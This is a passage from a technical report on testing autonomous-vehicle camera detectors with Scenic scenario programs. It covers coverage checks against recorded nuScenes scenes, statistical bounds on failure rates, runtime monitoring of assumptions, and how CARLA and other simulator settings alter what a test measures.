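The label matches if at least one pairing passes every step. The algorithm checks one property at a time because a single formula for the whole program quickly becomes too large to solve. It still has to combine some properties in one formula, for example when the program places two cars relative to the same random spot on the kerb and the label doesn't record that spot.

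One of the programs in the paper places a car 4 to 10 m ahead of the ego vehicle. Let $e$ be the recorded position of the ego vehicle, $u$ its direction as a vector of length 1, and $c$ the recorded position of the other car. Ignoring the lengths of the cars, the solver looks for a distance $d$ with

$$4 \le d \le 10 \quad \text{and} \quad c = e + d\,u.$$

If the other car is 12 m ahead, no such $d$ exists. None exists if the car is 7 m ahead and 5 cm to one side either, because the program puts it exactly on the line. Programs written to generate scenes often contain such exact placements, and real traffic almost never satisfies them. Kim and colleagues suggest changing the program to allow for noise in the labels.

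The algorithm was tested on 700 images from nuScenes, a public collection of labelled recordings. Three people searched the same images by hand, and an image counted as a human match only if all three chose it.

| Scenario | People | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at a junction, facing across the road or towards the ego vehicle | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing at a junction | 5 | 7 |
| Ego vehicle driving against traffic, with another vehicle within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
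| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the three people had agreed on, plus 20 others. Twelve of these fit the description. The algorithm picked the other eight by mistake because their labels were wrong. For example, a label might place a pedestrian in the junction who was really on the pavement. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, since an image counted as missed even if two of them had chosen it.

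The algorithm took between 7 and 40 minutes per scenario for the 700 images, while a person needed about an hour for all five scenarios. At the algorithm's speed, 3,000 scenes would take between half an hour and three hours per scenario. The running time grows exponentially with the number of objects if nobody knows in advance which object in the label corresponds to which in the program. The test images had at most four objects each.

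### Adapting the method to a coverage check

Kim and colleagues look for scenes that contain a given situation, so by default their definition ignores additional objects. A program with two cars also matches a street with two such cars and any number of other objects. For a coverage check, the reviewer needs the exact variant, mentioned in a footnote, which requires every object in the label to have a counterpart in the program. The running example still lacks the zero to six other vehicles in the table of decisions. An author who writes seven programs, one for each possible number of other vehicles, has to run the check against each program, and a scene is covered if one of them matches.

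The program needs two further changes. The line `on lane.centerline` puts the ego vehicle exactly in the middle of the lane, so practically every recorded scene would lie outside the support. The author could allow 0.8 m to either side. The noise from `mutate` lets too many scenes match, because it is normally distributed and the algorithm encodes a normal distribution as a condition that is always true. A car 300 m ahead on the same road could therefore match, although the program would practically never produce it. Replacing the noise with a `Range` that has fixed limits avoids this.

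The 2021 algorithm also can't handle the phrase `following ... from ... for`, which sets the gap. The reviewer can write a separate test that measures the gap along the lane, then run it on 10,000 scenes from the program to confirm that the test accepts them all. The author should make the other changes in the requirement's own program, because otherwise the check would apply to a different set of possible scenes from the one used to test the detector.

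*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to recordings, which are needed for a requirement on driving. To match, a recording's first scene must lie in the program's support, and the program must be able to produce the recorded actions for a chosen number of consecutive time steps. In the paper's example, a driver changes lane when a stationary car is closer than a threshold drawn from 1 to 15 m. The recording doesn't include the threshold, so the algorithm accepts both staying in the lane and changing lane when the car is 10 m away, but only staying when it is 20 m away.

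The algorithm gave the right answer for 16 of 20 videos, in about 0.06 seconds on average. With so few videos, its true accuracy could be anywhere between 56% and 94%. Kim and colleagues traced the errors to the labels, some of which came from a neural network that classified what each vehicle was doing. In one video, the network labelled a car that was turning left as switching from a left turn to a right turn. In a separate test with artificial recordings, the search exceeded its 10-second limit at eight objects, with up to 40,320 possible pairings.

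In these experiments, a program only had to match half of the recording. To show coverage, it has to match the whole recording, with every object included, because otherwise it may omit events in the other half.

### The share of road scenes outside the program

Suppose someone draws 3,000 road scenes independently and finds all of them inside the program's support. Then, at 95% confidence, at most about 0.1% of road scenes lie outside it. If three of the 3,000 scenes lie outside, the upper bound rises to 0.26%.

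The 0.1% applies only to the properties that the labels record. The nuScenes labels used in the 2021 experiment give each object's class, position and heading, so a perfect result would not show whether 50 mm/h is a high enough limit for rain or whether the program has enough car colours. The reviewer can get some other properties elsewhere, for example the sun's height from the time and place of the recording, and the rainfall from weather radar.

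The scenes must also be independent. A nuScenes video has 40 labelled images from 20 seconds of driving, so 3,000 images could come from only 75 videos. If the images within each video were nearly identical, the bound would be 3.9% instead of 0.1%. A better sample would have one scene from each of 3,000 drives, spread over the seasons and the region where the manufacturer will sell the car. The sample should include only scenes to which the requirement applies, which here are daytime scenes within the ODD with a car 10 to 100 m ahead. It must not leave out crowded scenes to save computing time, because these are more likely than most to lie outside the program.

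Wrong labels can distort the result in both directions. Someone will normally look at any scene that the check places outside the program and notice a false alarm, but nobody looks at the scenes placed inside unless the requirement demands it. If half of the scenes that are really outside have labels that put them inside, the true bound is 0.2%. The reviewer should take a random sample of the scenes placed inside and compare their labels with the images.

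When a scene lies outside the program's ranges, the author may widen a range to include it. The same 3,000 scenes are then no longer evidence of coverage, since anyone can widen ranges until every scene fits, so the revised program needs a new sample.

### From the program to failures on the road

A program with very wide ranges passes the coverage check easily but may be useless as a test. If the author replaced `Range(10, 100)` with `Range(10, 1000)`, only 9% of the cars would be within 100 m, and the detector's result would depend mostly on cars that the requirement doesn't cover. An estimate of failures on the road must account for the weights as well as the support.

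Let $P$ be the distribution that the program defines, $Q$ the distribution of scenes on the road, $A$ the program's support and $F$ the set of scenes in which the detector misses the car. The failure rate on the road has two parts:

$$Q(F) = Q(F \text{ inside } A) + Q(F \text{ outside } A)$$

Assume that no scene in $A$ is more than $k$ times as likely on the road as in the program. The part inside $A$ is then at most $k\,P(F)$. The part outside can't exceed the share of all road scenes that lie outside, even if the detector fails in every one of them. Together,

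$$Q(F) \le k\,P(F) + Q(\text{outside } A).$$

Suppose $k$ is 3, the detector misses 1% of the cars in the program's scenes, and 0.1% of road scenes lie outside the support. Then the failure rate on the road is at most 3.1%. If the 1% and the 0.1% are each upper bounds at 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. This does not account for uncertainty about $k$.

No amount of data can establish $k$ for every possible scene, so the reviewer sorts scenes into groups and compares each group's share of the road scenes with its share of the program's scenes. This assumes that the program's mixture within each group is about right. In the example with rain and distance, distant cars in rain make up 20% of the road scenes and 15% of the program's scenes, a road-to-program ratio of 1.33. The ratios for the other three groups are lower, so $k$ is 1.33.

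A detector that misses 5% of distant cars in rain and 0.2% of all others has a miss rate of 0.92% in the program and 1.16% on the road, so it meets a 1% limit in the test but exceeds it in use. The bound on its road miss rate is 1.23%. When the miss rate in each group is known, weighting these rates by the road shares is more accurate than using $k$. The bound is useful when the laboratory has only one overall rate. Too wide a range increases $k$. With `Range(10, 1000)`, for example, distances under 100 m become 11 times rarer in the program, and $k$ increases by the same factor.

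The derivation assumes that the detector does no worse on a real image than on a simulated image of the same scene. Whether that is true depends on the simulator. The derivation also assumes that the program describes everything that affects the detector's performance. If hazard lights make the detector less accurate and the program leaves them out, a road scene can match the program in every recorded property and still be much harder than its simulated counterpart. The formula would then give a bound that is too low.

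### Looking for missing variables

Crash statistics are a good place to start. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, sorts crashes into a typology of 37 pre-crash scenarios by what the vehicles were doing and what made the situation critical. In several of them, a car runs into one ahead that is stopped, braking or moving more slowly. For each relevant scenario, the reviewer can imagine the image just before the crash. A stopped car may have its hazard lights on or its boot open, and it may stand partly on the verge. The example program includes no hazard lights or open boots, and the acceptance list classes a car on the verge as impossible.

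But the typology describes movements and includes little about appearance. It is also based on crashes of human-driven cars, and human drivers rarely fail to recognise a van because of its colour. Collision reports on automated vehicles are more relevant, but there are far fewer of them.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026) combines collision reports with systematic enumeration to build a benchmark for driving software. Its 27 near-accident programs are based on reports published by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. A language model drafted each one from a one-paragraph summary, and most drafts needed only small corrections by hand. Another 200 programs cover ordinary driving. The paper scores two driving agents on how seriously they broke a set of driving rules. In three of four comparisons, the average score was worse in the near-accident programs than in the ordinary ones,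 which is some evidence that collision reports lead to conditions that enumeration doesn't reach.

For the ordinary programs, Chang and colleagues wrote a generator that combines manoeuvres with positions relative to the ego vehicle. With two other vehicles and a pedestrian, it can produce 3,232 distinct combinations. Each combination has seven entries, one for the ego vehicle's manoeuvre and two for each other road user (its position and its manoeuvre). They selected 100 of these combinations so that every other combination differs from at least one of the 100 in at most two entries.

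This is coverage only of the generator's own list, and the generator's options don't include weather, light or colour, which matter most to a camera. One road user accounts for two entries, so a combination at a distance of two can count as close to a selected program even if that road user is somewhere else and doing something else. The selection also deliberately spreads out the combinations, so their frequencies in the benchmark can't be used to estimate their frequencies on the road.

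Chang and colleagues write that the benchmark agrees with real-world driving data, citing the fact that its driving rules matched human judges' choice between two trajectories in 80.9% of cases. This supports the rules but not the choice of scenarios, so a program for a detector test would still need its own comparison with recorded scenes.

The reviewer can make this comparison with scene graphs instead of an SMT solver. A scene graph has a node for each object and an edge for each relation, such as "ahead of", "in the same lane as" or "within 10 m of". Scenes with the same graph count as one kind. The reviewer extracts graphs from the recordings and from the program's scenes, then looks for those that occur only in the recordings. If many recordings contain a car beside a parked lorry and the program has no such graph, the program lacks parked vehicles.

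The graphs also give an estimate of what the recordings have missed. The share of future scenes with a new kind of graph is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of scenes. With 90 such kinds in 3,000 scenes, about 3% of further scenes would have a graph that isn't in the data. This estimate depends on which relations the graphs contain. A graph that records only "ahead of" is the same whether a car is 12 m or 48 m ahead, and it leaves out rain unless someone adds it.

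An experiment by Fremont and colleagues suggests a way to find which variables deserve this attention. They started with an image in which their detector had marked a single car as three, a precision of 33.3%, and wrote several Scenic programs that reproduced the scene while varying some of its features. Precision rose to 80.3% when only the car's model and colour varied, and to 50.5% when only the background varied and the car kept its position relative to the camera. The car's appearance therefore seems to have contributed more to this failure than the background did. In later rounds, closeness to the camera and viewing angle also mattered, and the model made little difference when the car was close.

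A reviewer could do the same with a few dozen failures from real drives, after rebuilding each scene in the simulator. If a variable often affects whether the detector fails, its range and weights need good data, while variables that never matter can stay simple. The method can vary only features that the program or the simulator has, but it can still point to a missing variable indirectly. If the detector fails on the real image but succeeds on the rebuilt scene and all its variations, either the simulated images are unrealistic or the real scene contained something that the program leaves out.

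### Rare conditions that nobody listed

Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that surprises on the road may follow a heavy-tailed distribution. There may be so many kinds of rare event that they matter collectively, even though hardly anyone will meet the same kind twice. If so, fixing each surprise after it occurs barely reduces the number of future surprises.

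Suppose 0.1% of road scenes contain something the program lacks, and a developer examines a million scenes and adds everything new to the program. If ten kinds of things are missing, each present in one scene out of 10,000, the developer will find them all. If 100,000 kinds are missing, each present in one scene out of 100 million, the developer will add about 1,000 of them, and about 99% will still be missing.

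The coverage check can't distinguish these cases, because both have the same share of scenes outside the support. The objection also becomes more serious as detectors improve. A gap of 0.1% adds little to a failure rate of 1% in the program. But if the failure rate is 0.01% and $k = 3$, the bound is 0.13%, and more than three quarters of it comes from untested scenes. Showing that at most 0.01% of road scenes lie outside the support would take about 30,000 recorded scenes, all of them inside it. The bound counts every scene outside the support as a failure. The detector will find the car in many of those scenes, but no test has shown how often.

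One reply is that development can continue after approval. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each contribute 100 independent scenes a day would produce 10 million scenes a day. In 30 days, about 95% of the 100,000 rare kinds of scene would occur at least once in the fleet. These occurrences help only if someone notices them, and by then the cars are already on the road. The vehicle also needs a safe response to untested conditions.

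### Monitoring the assumptions

A vehicle can check some of the program's assumptions directly. A rain sensor can show whether the rain is within the permitted range, the clock and the position give the height of the sun, and the map gives the number of lanes. A radar can measure the distance to the car ahead without relying on the camera. These checks test whether conditions are within the program's ranges. If the manufacturer also keeps the measurements, it can use them over time to check whether the program's weights and the dependence between variables were right.

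Deciding which assumptions are worth monitoring is harder. In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) formalized the earlier proposal to derive them from the system itself. Engineers normally describe the environment first and then test the system in it. In Seshia's approach, an algorithm starts from the system and works out assumptions that are sufficient for correct operation and easy to check while driving. Seshia described a solution to a simplified version of the problem in temporal logic planning, where the system's goals are formulas about what must happen over time.

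The braking example from *ScenicProver* shows why an assumption must be both sufficient for a proof and possible for the vehicle to check. A vehicle can detect rain, so it can check the assumption of clear air for the laser sensor. The assumption about the width of the car ahead for the radar may be sufficient for a proof, but the vehicle can't monitor it if no sensor measures the width reliably. A scenario program helps to judge how practical an assumption is. If it rains in 30% of the program's scenes, a vehicle that relied on the laser alone would have to stop or hand over control in at least 30% of them.

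Data can also supply the assumptions. Chen et al. (2019), in *Counter-Example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, learn conservative limits that contain the behaviour of the environment with high probability. If the system fails verification within these limits, the algorithm uses the counterexamples to refine the limits. One of their two case studies, a lane change, uses recordings of human drivers. Learned limits could replace a guessed range in a program, although they provide no weights for the values within it.

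Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, generated assumptions for the taxiing aircraft that uses the TaxiNet network. They modelled only the controller and the aircraft's movement, and allowed the network to give any estimate, however wrong. They counted a state as an error if the aircraft had left the taxiway or turned too far. The algorithm works backwards from these errors to find the sequences of estimates that could lead to them. All other sequences together form the weakest assumption, which restricts the network no more than safety requires.

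This allows harmless mistakes. Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the centreline and pointing right. The network may report that it is on the centreline and pointing right, or to the right and pointing straight ahead. Both reports are wrong, but the controller turns left either way. A requirement on perception can use such conditions to define which errors matter. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that Boeing, their industry partner, is already using them to work out requirements for the network.

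The assumption can also serve as an onboard monitor, in a version that needs only the network's estimates and not the aircraft's true position. It is small enough for this, with 7 states at the coarsest resolution and 301 at the finest, compared with 99 and 92,709 for the model of the controller and aircraft.

The drawback is that the monitor would often interrupt the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and calculated the probability that the monitor would detect a violation. For both networks, this probability approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate one. A monitor with a 1% chance of triggering at each step would trigger within 300 steps in 95% of runs. Many of these alarms would be unnecessary, because the monitor triggers as soon as safety is no longer certain.

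These assumptions concern the network's outputs, not the weather or the road, so the monitor can react to a problem that nobody listed, as long as the problem leads to a forbidden sequence of estimates. It doesn't identify the cause, so an engineer has to look at the recording and work out which variable the program lacks. The guarantee also depends on the model of how the aircraft moves, and a gust that pushes the aircraft sideways could invalidate it without changing the estimates.

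The car in the running example can also compare its sensors, saving a recording whenever the radar detects a vehicle ahead that the camera has missed, or when the camera first detects a car at 40 m that it should have detected at 60 m. These recordings can reveal variables missing from the program that no monitor of rain or sunlight would detect. They won't include a car that both sensors miss throughout.

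### A clause for coverage

The following paragraphs could complete the clause from the earlier sections. The figures are again examples.

> 10. Before approval, an independent party records 3,000 drives in the sales region over one year. From each drive, it draws one scene at random from those within the ODD that have a car 10 to 100 m ahead. Every drawn scene shall lie within the support of the program, as determined by `coverage.py`. The report lists the properties that the labels contain.
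> 11. For each group of scenes in `groups.csv`, the group's share among the recorded scenes shall be at most 1.5 times its share in the program.
> 12. Cars in use shall save every scene in which another sensor or a later image shows that the detector missed a car. The manufacturer reviews these scenes every month and proposes changes to the program every six months. A changed program receives a new version number and a new sample of recorded scenes.

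Clause 10 is strict, because a program with just 0.02% of road scenes outside its support passes only 55% of the time. A manufacturer may therefore prefer a larger sample that allows a few scenes outside. The groups in clause 11 can't be too small, because a group that makes up 1% of road scenes will appear only about 30 times in the sample, and chance alone can change that number by a third. The drives don't all have to come from the manufacturer's own cars, but the camera position and labels in the recordings must suit the check.

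Clause 12 changes the definition of the test while cars approved under an older version are still on the road. The requirement should state whether the detector in those cars has to pass the new version and, if so, by when. Without such a rule, the manufacturer has a reason to leave rare conditions out of the program, because each one it adds could show that the cars already sold don't comply.

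## How the simulator changes what the program means

The bound on road failures in the previous section assumes that the detector does no worse on a real image than on a simulated image of the same scene. A scenario program can't support this assumption, because the images come from the simulator. If $R$ stands for the simulator's renderer, the laboratory measures

$$\Pr_{e \sim E}\,[\,S \text{ misses the car in the image } R(e)\,].$$

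The program defines $E$, while the simulator, its version, its 3D models and its settings define $R$. In a test that runs over time, the simulator's physics also determines where the cars go.

### From the word "rain" to an image

The running example contains the line `param weather = Discrete({'dry': 0.7, 'rain': 0.3})` and uses Scenic's general driving library. Fremont and colleagues show scenes from one program that uses this library in both CARLA and LGSVL, another driving simulator. They guarantee that such a program will run in every simulator that supports the library, but not that it will define the same test. Each simulator's own library has different car models, which vary in length and width, so the constraints reject different scenes. Changing the simulator therefore changes $E$ as well as $R$.

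In *Grand Theft Auto V*, the weather is one of 14 named types. A plugin passes the type to the game's internal functions, so a program's author can choose rain but not a rate, such as 5 or 50 mm/h. Because the game is closed-source, a reviewer has to judge from the images how hard it rains and whether the road gets wet.

CARLA gives the author more control. According to the source code of Scenic's CARLA library, `weather` can be the name of a preset, such as `ClearSunset`, or a dictionary of numbers. Neither `dry` nor `rain` is a preset, so someone has to translate them into one of these forms. A preset like `ClearSunset` also fixes the height of the sun. The library has no parameter called `sunHeight`, so the line `param sunHeight = Range(0, 60)` has no effect unless someone adds code to read it. If the program doesn't mention weather, the library picks one of the presets with equal probability,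 so the expected share of scenes with rain is the share of presets that include rain.

The dictionary also needs care because CARLA has separate numbers for cloudiness, precipitation, water deposits on the ground and wetness, all zero by default. A program that sets only precipitation therefore specifies rain from a cloudless sky onto a dry road. Precipitation runs from 0 to 100 without a unit and, according to older Scenic documentation, "only affects the RGB camera sensor". If so, a simulated laser sensor works as well in heavy rain as in clear air, and a test of a car that combines camera and laser would be too easy. In another simulator, according to monoDrive's *Weather*, the weather changes both the visual and the physical effects of the simulation.

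### Settings outside the program

CARLA does a lot of processing to turn these numbers into an image, as *Weather.cpp* in its source code shows. The file dates from 2026 and is newer than CARLA 0.9.15, the version in the example requirement.

The light that falls on a level road is proportional to the sine of the sun's angle above the horizon, and the renderer already accounts for this. A setting controls how strongly the simulator applies the sine a second time, and its default value almost switches this off. The setting matters most when the sun is low. A comment in the code warns that applying the sine twice would leave 0.3% of the midday light when the sun is 3° up. Applying it once leaves about 5%. Two laboratories with different values could therefore run the same program with the same seed, and one would have sunlight on the road nearly 20 times weaker than the other.

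Shadows used to depend on the map. According to another comment, the standard sky stored a strength of 0.3 for indirect sunlight, while the map Town10 stored 3. The code now sets it to 1 by default, which is the physically correct value. Before that change, an author who moved a program to Town10 for its roads would also have changed the shadows.

The scales can also be uneven. In an optional rendering style for overcast skies, cloud density is 10 at a cloudiness of 90, 38 at 95 and 247 at 100. An author who writes `Range(90, 100)` for cloudiness would get densities between 10 and 38 in half of the scenes and between 38 and 247 in the other half.

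The programmers chose many of these values to make the image look good. For example, they draw the moon at almost four times its real width. That is reasonable in a general-purpose simulator, but it means a realistic-looking image is not evidence that the light levels are correct.

### Physics and time steps

A Scenic behaviour issues actions, and the simulator calculates their effects. In the example of the driver who brakes for pedestrians, the action is a braking strength of about 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Suppose one simulator turns this into a deceleration of 6 m/s² and another into 8 m/s² (invented figures). From 15 m/s, the car stops after 18.8 m in the first and 14.1 m in the second. The 4.7 m difference is almost as large as the 5 m safety distance in the red-light experiment.

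By default, the CARLA library runs behaviours and checks constraints every 0.1 seconds. Two cars that approach each other at a combined 20 m/s move 2 m closer between checks, so a driver who should react at a distance of 10 m may react at 8 m. A shorter time step makes the reaction distance more exact but requires more computation. The requirement has to specify the time step, because the same program run with a different time step is a different test.

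*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows how such differences affect a complete system. The same lane-keeping software followed clearly different paths along the same road in three simulators. In a moving test, a small difference in the image changes the steering, which changes the next image. One road doesn't show how often the verdict changes, but the paper also cites earlier studies in which a second simulator could not reproduce failures found in the first. Possible causes, according to the paper, include bugs, poor synchronization between the simulator and the test software, and flakiness, meaning that the same test gives different results when repeated. Developers usually can't trace or fix such problems because they use the simulator as it is.

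Flakiness doesn't bias a failure rate if the laboratory runs each random scene once and counts the result, because the rate then averages over the simulator's randomness as well as the program's. Counting a miss only when a second run confirms it would lower the rate. For example, if 2% of scenes cause a miss in half of their runs and the others never do, the measured miss rate would fall from 1% to 0.5%. The requirement should therefore state that the first run counts, even if the supplier later shows a successful repeat. Under a universal requirement, a scene that fails only sometimes is still a violation, though the approver may have trouble demonstrating it.

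### Apollo in simulation and on the track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares simulated results with those from a real car running the Apollo driving software. The team wrote the scenarios in Scenic, stated the safety property formally, and searched for failures in the LGSVL simulator. This was the search mentioned earlier, in which about 2% of 1,294 simulated right turns were unsafe. They then selected seven test cases, recreated them in 23 runs on a test track, and compared the recordings.

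| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 |

The simulation was useful for finding failures, since five of the six unsafe track runs came from cases that had also been unsafe in simulation. The figures say much less about the failure rate. Assume for a moment that the same proportions hold for all 1,294 cases. The share of unsafe cases on the track would then be

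$$0.02 \times \tfrac{5}{8} + 0.98 \times \tfrac{1}{15} \approx 7.8\%,$$

almost four times the simulated rate, and more than four fifths of these failures would come from cases that were safe in simulation. This estimate depends heavily on one unsafe run out of 15, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. The team also didn't draw the seven cases at random, and several runs of one case are not independent. But a figure of "2% in simulation" clearly can't stand in for a figure on the track.

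Fremont and colleagues also repeated each test five times in simulation, and the repeats differed. They concluded that the simulation wasn't accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car. The ScenicProver guarantees of Vin and colleagues also cover only the simulated system, and running more simulations would not change that. Their proof assumes that the runs are independent and all begin from the same hidden state of the simulator. If something carries over from one run to the next, the test script has to restart the simulator before each run.

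### Comparing real and simulated images

The track study tested a whole vehicle, so it can't show how much of the disagreement came from the images. For a detector, the approver can compare images directly. The reviewer takes recorded scenes, rebuilds each one in the simulator from its labels, draws any property the labels lack from the program, and runs the detector on both images. The result for 1,000 scenes might look like this (invented figures):

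| | Found in simulated image | Missed in simulated image |
|---|---|---|
| Found in real image | 965 | 15 |
| Missed in real image | 15 | 5 |

The detector misses 2% of the cars in both the real and the simulated images, but of the 20 cars it misses in the real images, it misses only 5 in the simulated ones. Comparing only the averages would therefore make the simulator look more accurate than it is. Their agreement may be a coincidence that disappears with the next version of the detector.

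The 15 cars missed only in the real image are the ones that matter for a guarantee. Let $\delta$ be the share of road scenes of this kind. Every real miss within the program's support is either also a miss in simulation or part of $\delta$, so the earlier bound becomes

$$Q(F_{\text{real}}) \le k\,P(F_{\text{sim}}) + Q(\text{outside } A) + \delta.$$

With 15 such scenes in 1,000, the 95% upper bound on $\delta$ is 2.3%. Adding this to the bound on road failures in the previous section's example raises it from 3.1% to 5.4%. Misses caused by a variable that the program lacks also count towards $\delta$, so the bound covers them.

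### Remedies and their costs

The easiest way to keep a program's meaning from changing is to name everything that affects the image, including the simulator's version, maps, car models, graphics settings and any picture used as the sky. This makes the test repeatable but doesn't make it realistic, and it preserves the simulator's bugs. The named version may also become hard to run. LG stopped developing its LGSVL simulator in 2022, so anyone who had named it in a requirement would have to maintain it or replace it.

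Physical units make the author's intention clear. In OpenSCENARIO DSL, ASAM's *Environment actors* gives the intensity of precipitation as a speed, which can be written in millimetres per hour. In OpenSCENARIO XML, ASAM's *Class Weather* defines fog by its visual range. But someone still has to convert these units into the simulator's settings. Suppose one laboratory maps 0–50 mm/h onto CARLA's 0–100 in proportion, and another uses a logarithmic scale with the same end points. For rain of 5 mm/h, the first laboratory sets 10 and the second sets 46. The requirement should therefore include the conversion table, and somebody has to check the table against measurements.

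An acceptance test for rendering can do this for some effects. In uniform fog, the contrast of a dark target against the horizon falls with distance $d$ according to

$$C(d) = C_0 \times 0.05^{\,d/V},$$

where $C_0$ is the contrast close up and $V$ is the visual range, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. With a visual range of 1,000 m, a target 100 m away should keep 74% of its contrast. If it keeps 90% in the simulated image, the fog is much too thin and really corresponds to a visual range of 2.8 km. The light on the road is just as easy to check against a light meter. Spray, reflections and drops on the windscreen have no such simple formula, so they need comparison with real images.

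Running the test in two simulators can reveal errors specific to one of them, but the requirement has to define what counts as agreement. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a detector misses 1.5% of cars in each simulator, including 0.5% that it misses in both. If only shared misses count, the rate is 0.5% and the detector passes. It fails if it has to meet the limit in each simulator separately, and it also fails if a miss in either one counts, because the rate is then 2.5%. Separate limits are the best choice for a requirement, since counting only shared misses lets a supplier pass because one simulator is too easy.

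Using a second simulator also takes work beyond doubling the computing time. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) replicated driver-assistance tests in a second simulator, which required porting the system under test so that both simulators ran the same software. The maps and cars also have to match. Agreement between the simulators means less if they share components. CARLA and monoDrive, for example, both use the Unreal Engine, so they may share some rendering errors.

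Regulators have begun to require evidence about simulation tools. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the type approval of fully automated vehicles, as adopted in 2022, requires manufacturers who rely on simulation to show that their tools are credible in terms of capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. It sets no measure or threshold for how closely simulated rain must resemble real rain, so the manufacturer has to propose and defend both. An approver should check for later amendments and for the corresponding United Nations rules.

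For the running example, the following paragraphs would cover the simulator. The figures are again examples.

> 13. `conversion.csv` lists rainfall in mm/h, light on the road in lux and visual range in metres, with the simulator settings for each. The archive in clause 1 also contains the simulator's installer, car models and graphics settings.
> 14. Before each test, the laboratory renders the 50 scenes in `reference.csv`. The light on the road and the contrast of a target at 100 m shall be within 10% of the listed values, which were measured on a test track.
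> 15. An independent party rebuilds the 3,000 recorded scenes from clause 10 in the simulator. The share of scenes in which the detector misses the car in the real image but finds it in the simulated one shall be at most 0.5%, shown at 95% confidence. This allows up to 8 such scenes.

If the test in clause 15 fails, the detector's simulated results no longer support a claim about its performance on the road, though the detector itself may be no worse than before. The requirement should specify what happens next, for instance that the laboratory must improve the renderer or test on real images instead. A new version of the detector needs a new comparison, which takes little work because the images already exist.

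The recordings give less assurance in rain than in dry weather. If it rains in 12% of the recorded scenes, only 360 of them are rainy, and even if none of these contains a real-only miss, the upper bound on the rate of such misses in rain is 0.8%. An approver who wants the same assurance in both conditions needs more recordings in the rain.
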